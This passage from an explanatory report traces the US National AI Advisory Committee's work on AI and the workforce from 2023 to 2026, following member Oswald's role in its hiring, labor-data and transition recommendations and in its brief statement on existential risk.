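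On protecting workers, the four had the better argument. Discrimination law protects people from unequal treatment on grounds such as race, sex or disability. Software that sets an exhausting pace for every warehouse worker may break no discrimination law, and a voluntary framework gives those workers nothing to enforce. The committee could only reply that new laws might take years, which is a reason to use existing tools in the meantime but doesn't show that they are sufficient.

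Oswald added no individual statement, so the report does not show which side he favored. When the committee reorganized its working groups after the first year, it created one on "Rights-Respecting AI" and another on "AI in Work and the Workforce".

### What became of the main proposals by 2026

A NIST spokesperson told Nextgov that it was up to the President and the National AI Initiative Office to decide how to apply the recommendations (*First AI advisory committee report stresses getting regulatory balance right*).

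**Risk management in agencies.** The government took a broader approach than a three-agency pilot. In memorandum M-24-10 of March 2024, OMB set minimum safeguards for agencies' riskier uses of AI and encouraged agencies to draw on the NIST framework as well. It also told them to appoint chief AI officers, which was close to another of the committee's recommendations. The Trump administration replaced the memorandum in April 2025 but kept the officers and required safeguards for "high-impact" AI. Agencies must therefore manage some AI risks, but using the NIST framework remains voluntary.

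Federal policy on enforcement against discrimination moved away from the committee's advice. In April 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14281, directing agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases, in which a complainant can challenge a practice without proving that the employer meant to discriminate. This matters especially for algorithms, which can disadvantage a group without anyone intending it. The EEOC's plan to rescind the 1978 Guidelines goes in the same direction. Applicants can still sue under Title VII, but they have less reason to expect federal help.

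The gaps the committee described in labor statistics have not closed. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up with jobs* found in 2026 that jobs created by new technologies can be hard to capture in standard data, and offered local workforce leaders five ways to cope. Monroe (2026), in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, examined the federal data collections that might show how AI is affecting work.

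A dispute about missing office jobs illustrates the difficulty. In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and RAISE US estimated that the country had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if its pre-pandemic trend had continued (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*, Axios). White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, when the committee debated its draft, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The two organizations attributed the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs and named AI as a possible cause.

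The estimate depends on the assumption that white-collar employment would otherwise have kept growing at its old rate. Higher interest rates or a correction after heavy hiring during the pandemic recovery could also have slowed that growth. Layoff counts don't help separate these causes, because they don't include jobs that employers never filled.

*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, compares new graduates by college major. For those whose majors were most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because graduates moved into lower-paying sectors. Comparing majors can rule out shocks that hit all graduates equally, so this is better evidence of an AI effect than the national shortfall. It is not conclusive, because a slump in software hiring for some other reason could produce a similar pattern.

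## Later advice on workers and Oswald's public statements, 2023 to 2026

The committee published its first report in May 2023 and had finished planning a new set of working groups by June, according to NIST. Oswald joined only one, AI in Work and the Workforce. Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO and Trooper Sanders led it, and Reggie Townsend of SAS Institute was the only other member, according to NAIAC's *Year-Two Insights Report* (2024). Oswald had worked on trustworthy AI in the first year, but that subject passed to a group on safety, trust and rights led by Janet Haven, Daniel Ho and Christina Montgomery.

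Those assignments date from April 2024. The committee's archived web page from January 2025, NAIAC (2025), lists the same four names. Neither document gives the membership for autumn 2023, when the committee adopted most of its separate recommendations about workers. Sayan Chakraborty of Workday and the law professor Frank Pasquale, who had both served on the first-year workforce group, stayed on the committee until early 2024. Oswald may have helped draft the 2023 proposals, but the lists don't show whether he did.

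### Three proposals from late 2023

On 27 June 2023 the committee heard from seven representatives of unions and union federations at a session on education, immigration, labor and trade. The proposals that followed in October and November focused on skills and careers.

The one with the grandest title is NAIAC's *National Campaign on Lifelong AI Career Success* (2023). It is meant for "later-in-life workers", especially veterans, military spouses and people who care for children or relatives. The committee wanted the administration to do four things:

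- counter the belief that such workers are unsuited to high-tech jobs
- promote their value to the economy
- reach out to them with help in moving between jobs on the strength of their skills
- obtain "measurable commitments" from employers on hiring, mentoring, training and decent working conditions

Many people assume that older workers can't learn new skills. Older workers also make up a disproportionate share of the long-term unemployed and of people who have given up looking for work. Veterans often earn much less when they return to civilian work. Military spouses struggle to keep up professional certifications, and caregivers struggle to return to work after years away.

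These are real problems, but the proposal is thin. The committee named no lead agency, budget or target. It did not specify what employers should measure, so a company could meet its commitment by counting training sessions without hiring anyone. The category is also muddled, since a military spouse or a new parent may be 25. The proposal barely addresses AI. Its footnotes cite work on older workers, veterans, military spouses and caregivers, none of it about AI, and the committee offered no evidence that AI would affect these groups differently from other workers.

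In October 2023, the committee argued for a "Second Chance Skills and Opportunity Moonshot". It wrote in its second-year report that generative AI seems to improve the work of middling performers in tasks such as writing, and may close the gap between them and the best. Employers were also putting more weight on skills and short credentials. The committee concluded that more adults could reach good jobs, and that the government should support those who need a second chance.

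That argument creates a problem for hiring tests, which Oswald studies. If AI narrows the gap between average and excellent writers, a writing test that applicants take without AI may no longer predict how well they will write on the job. Allowing AI might make the test more realistic, or it might give everyone nearly the same score. To find out, an employer would have to compare scores from both versions with later job performance.

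The third proposal was a national campaign to teach people about AI. In *Enhancing AI Literacy for the United States of America* (2023), NAIAC asked the government to prioritize several groups, including students, current workers and adults whose jobs AI is most likely to displace. Learning about AI does not replace lost wages, however, and the committee did not propose income support until later.

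### The statement on existential risk

In October 2023 the committee also took a position on existential risk, the possibility that AI could cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. NAIAC wrote in the two-sentence *On AI and Existential Risk* (2023) that arguments about existential risk "should not detract from the necessity of addressing existing risks of AI" and should not crowd out discussion of AI's benefits.

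In May, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Center for AI Safety, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). NAIAC heard from Bengio directly in August.

The committee gave no reasons for its statement. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* makes the usual argument for this side of the debate, that a rogue AI that wipes out humanity is very unlikely and would face many physical obstacles, while researchers have already documented harm from existing systems. Working on those known harms would also give people chances to catch more serious dangers along the way.

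Thomas Larsen, who ran an advocacy group called the Center for AI Policy, had sent the committee the opposite case on 18 October, in the only written comment for the next day's meeting, according to NIST's *NAIAC Public Comments*. In the group's *NAIAC Public Comment* (2023), Larsen saw a significant chance that AI systems would pose serious threats to national security within three to ten years. He wrote that the computing power used to train advanced systems had been growing about 4.2-fold a year and would increase roughly 1,300-fold in five years if that rate continued. He added that AI was starting to speed up AI research. He wanted a registry of advanced chips, licenses for the most powerful models, and a regulator able to pause dangerous projects in an emergency.

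Larsen's argument points to a weakness in the statement, though he wasn't responding to it. A government can study discrimination in hiring after it happens, compensate people and correct the software. Because it can't do that after a catastrophe, it has to build safeguards while the danger is still uncertain. More computing power does not prove that a system will be dangerous, and Larsen conceded that past forecasts had erred in both directions. Even so, a moderate probability of danger within ten years would justify starting early.

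The committee's wording is compatible with all of this. The committee did not deny the risk. NAIAC's *The Potential Future Risks of AI* (2023), from the same month, listed dangers to global security alongside those to job markets and privacy, and in December the committee recommended setting up an AI Safety Institute at NIST. The statement is hard to disagree with, but it is not much use to an official who has to divide money or staff between the two kinds of risk. The civil rights investigators the committee had asked for and the model inspectors Larsen wanted would be different people with different training, so one effort need not reduce the other, although both compete for Congress's attention.

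The text has no signatures or vote count, so it is evidence of the committee's position but not of Oswald's own views on existential risk.

### From retraining to "just transitions"

The workforce group took a broader approach in 2024. According to NAIAC's *Meeting Minutes* (2024), its February plans covered new ways to measure labor output, a new model for education after high school, and ways to protect workers and enforce their rights. It also wanted to shift support for workers from training in AI tools to a "just transition", a term that usually means the people harmed by an economic change should not bear the losses alone.

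By May the group was criticizing "today's narrow reliance on reskilling". It planned to look at how workers could get the money and time, as well as the training, to prepare for a different job. It also wanted to look beyond gross domestic product and measure well-being, quality of life and mobility, because economic output and workers' livelihoods might diverge.

For example, suppose ten clerks at an insurance office process 1,000 claims a week. The office adopts AI, and six clerks now process 1,200. Output rises 20%, and output per clerk doubles from 100 claims to 200. If each clerk's pay stays the same, the wage bill falls 40%. The productivity figures would look like a success, but they wouldn't show whether the other four clerks found work, how long it took, or what it paid.

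New measures can mislead too. A mobility index that only counts job changes would treat a promotion the same as a layoff followed by worse work. Someone with Oswald's training would ask for evidence that the index actually measures mobility. But the group on AI futures, under Ramayya Krishnan and Haniyeh Mahmoudian, was also working on measurement, so the subject alone doesn't show that the idea came from Oswald.

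The workforce group gathered evidence mainly through public panels. In April 2024, three speakers, including the law professor Ifeoma Ajunwa, discussed the transition for workers. The panel on 1 August included Stuart Andreason of the Burning Glass Institute and Trey Causey of the job site Indeed, according to NAIAC's *Agenda* (2024). In September the speakers included Nicole Smith, an economist at Georgetown University, and Gil Alterovitz, the senior AI official at the Department of Veterans Affairs. Sanders and Ballantyne were to moderate. Oswald has no speaking role on the August or September agenda.

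The committee took up draft proceedings on "AI and Just Transitions for American Workers" at its meeting in San Diego on 10 October 2024. NAIAC's *Archived Information* (2025), a list of its work up to 21 January 2025, includes the proceedings among its "non-decisional" documents, with copies available from NIST on request. Proceedings normally record what speakers told a meeting, not advice the committee adopted. Of the four plans from February 2024, only the one on transitions had led to its own document by 21 January 2025. The list contains nothing devoted to new labor measures, education after high school or the enforcement of workers' rights.

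The committee's later advice includes a September 2024 recommendation on field testing, but it concerns AI used by law enforcement rather than workplace tools. The committee's Law Enforcement Subcommittee, of which Oswald was not a member, prepared it. NAIAC's *Draft Agenda* (2024) shows that the recommendations passed with edits on 22 July and that a vote on the accompanying findings was due on 4 September. Testing a tool where people will use it would make just as much sense for hiring software, but the committee issued no separate recommendation of that kind for employers.

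### The report for the Trump administration

The committee began discussing a report for the next president in October 2024, before the election, and considered an early version in December. By January 2025, the text addressed President Trump by name and cited orders from his first term. To show continuity, the committee incorrectly wrote that he had signed its founding Act in December 2019. He had vetoed the defense bill that contained the Act, and Congress overrode the veto on 1 January 2021.

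The report makes two proposals about the workforce, the first of its ten subjects. One is for the administration to include AI and work in its regular dealings with governors, mayors and state legislators, and to announce a national summit on "AI and American prosperity" within the first year. The committee reasoned that local conditions would largely determine how AI affects workers, and that states were already writing their own laws.

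Under the other proposal, federal agencies would agree on a common strategy to help people who have lost their jobs to AI or may lose them, combining useful training with accessible public assistance. The committee pointed out that someone between jobs may need food, health care and housing as well as training, and that the programs are often too hard to navigate. Elsewhere in the report, it suggested a "GI Bill" for AI skills, named after the law that paid for veterans' education.

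This was a clear improvement on the first-year report, which had offered displaced workers little beyond better statistics. It is also closer to the work of Sanders, whose former organization helped people claim benefits, than to anything Oswald had published. The committee did not estimate the cost of either proposal.

The workforce section omits much of the group's earlier agenda, including the new measures of well-being and the protection of workers' rights. In his executive order of October 2023, President Biden had warned against AI that worsens job quality or encourages excessive surveillance of workers. The committee counted that passage in its second-year report as a response to the joint statement by Haven, Ballantyne, Pasquale and Liz O'Sullivan. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, eight days before the committee voted.

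The committee also made no proposal on hiring tests. It came closest in a footnote on Trump's 2020 order about skills-based hiring for federal jobs. Elsewhere, the report calls for more funding to evaluate AI systems and for a shared federal framework to test them, which could in principle cover software that government agencies use to rank applicants.

The committee adopted the report, although the copy in circulation is marked "draft". FedScoop reported that members voted in favor of it on 28 January 2025, and MeriTalk's *Fed AI Committee Offers Recommendations for Trump* also described it as approved. A person familiar with the document told Nextgov/FCW that after the vote it was to go to NIST and the Secretary of Commerce, and eventually to the White House (*AI advisory committee has voted to finalize transition recommendations*, 2025). These accounts do not establish how Oswald voted.

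### Oswald in meetings and in public

The published minutes record little of what Oswald argued. He was absent for all four votes on 22 February 2024, when the committee adopted the Law Enforcement Subcommittee's roadmap and three recommendations about openness in police use of AI.

Oswald attended a listening session on 10 July 2024, where outside experts discussed hiring at some length. Susan Scott Parker, an adviser on disability and business, wanted federal agencies to test AI-based personnel software together and work out best practices. She suggested that such products could carry "buyer beware" warnings until regulation arrived. Amalea Smirniotopoulos of the NAACP Legal Defense Fund argued for choosing less discriminatory AI models even when they are slightly less effective. Her position may go a little further than the 1978 federal hiring guidelines, under which the less discriminatory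 alternative should be "substantially equally valid".

Members then asked how federal purchasing rules could promote fair use of AI in hiring, and what drives private employers' choice of personnel software. They also asked how to compare an AI tool with the older method when nobody has good data on the older method. NAIAC's *Listening Session Minutes* (2024) attribute the questions only to "members". The last one may have come from Oswald, who had argued in 2021 that new hiring tools should have to beat established tests, or from any of the five others who attended (Sanders, Haven, Miriam Vogel, David Danks and Susan Gonzales).

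Outside the committee, Oswald spoke to a National Academies panel on AI and the future of work on 7 December 2022, eight months into his term. The appendix to the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) lists him under his university and does not summarize his remarks. Two other NAIAC members, Jack Clark and James Manyika, had spoken to the panel that summer, also identified by employer.

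In 2024 a House committee approved the Workforce for AI Trust Act, a bill to train experts who can build trustworthy AI systems. Rice University's *Rice expert available to discuss House bill on workforce and AI* offered journalists an interview with Oswald and mentioned his NAIAC seat among his qualifications. The university called his expertise "directly relevant," but the notice does not give his opinion of the bill, so it is not evidence that he endorsed it.

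In an announcement of his research grant, Oswald asked how employers can know that an AI-based assessment is any good. He was speaking as an investigator on the study, not for the committee.

### The committee since 2025

In January 2025 the committee had 27 members, and 23 of them, including Oswald, had terms due to end that April. The other four had joined in September 2024 with terms until September 2027. They were Beth Cobert, a former acting head of the federal personnel office; Aneesh Chopra of the health data company Arcadia; Angie Cooper of Heartland Forward; and Christopher Howard of Arizona State University. They joined while the other 23 were still serving, so they were additions rather than replacements.

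NIST has not named any successors on the committee's page. As of 22 July 2026, NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)* listed no scheduled meetings and offered a list of current members on request. NIST was still accepting nominations and said that members might have to advise on subjects in the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025. The committee still exists on paper, with a legal duty to advise on the workforce.

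Anything Oswald has said about AI and work since April 2025 is the view of a former committee member, unless the Secretary of Commerce gave him a second term.
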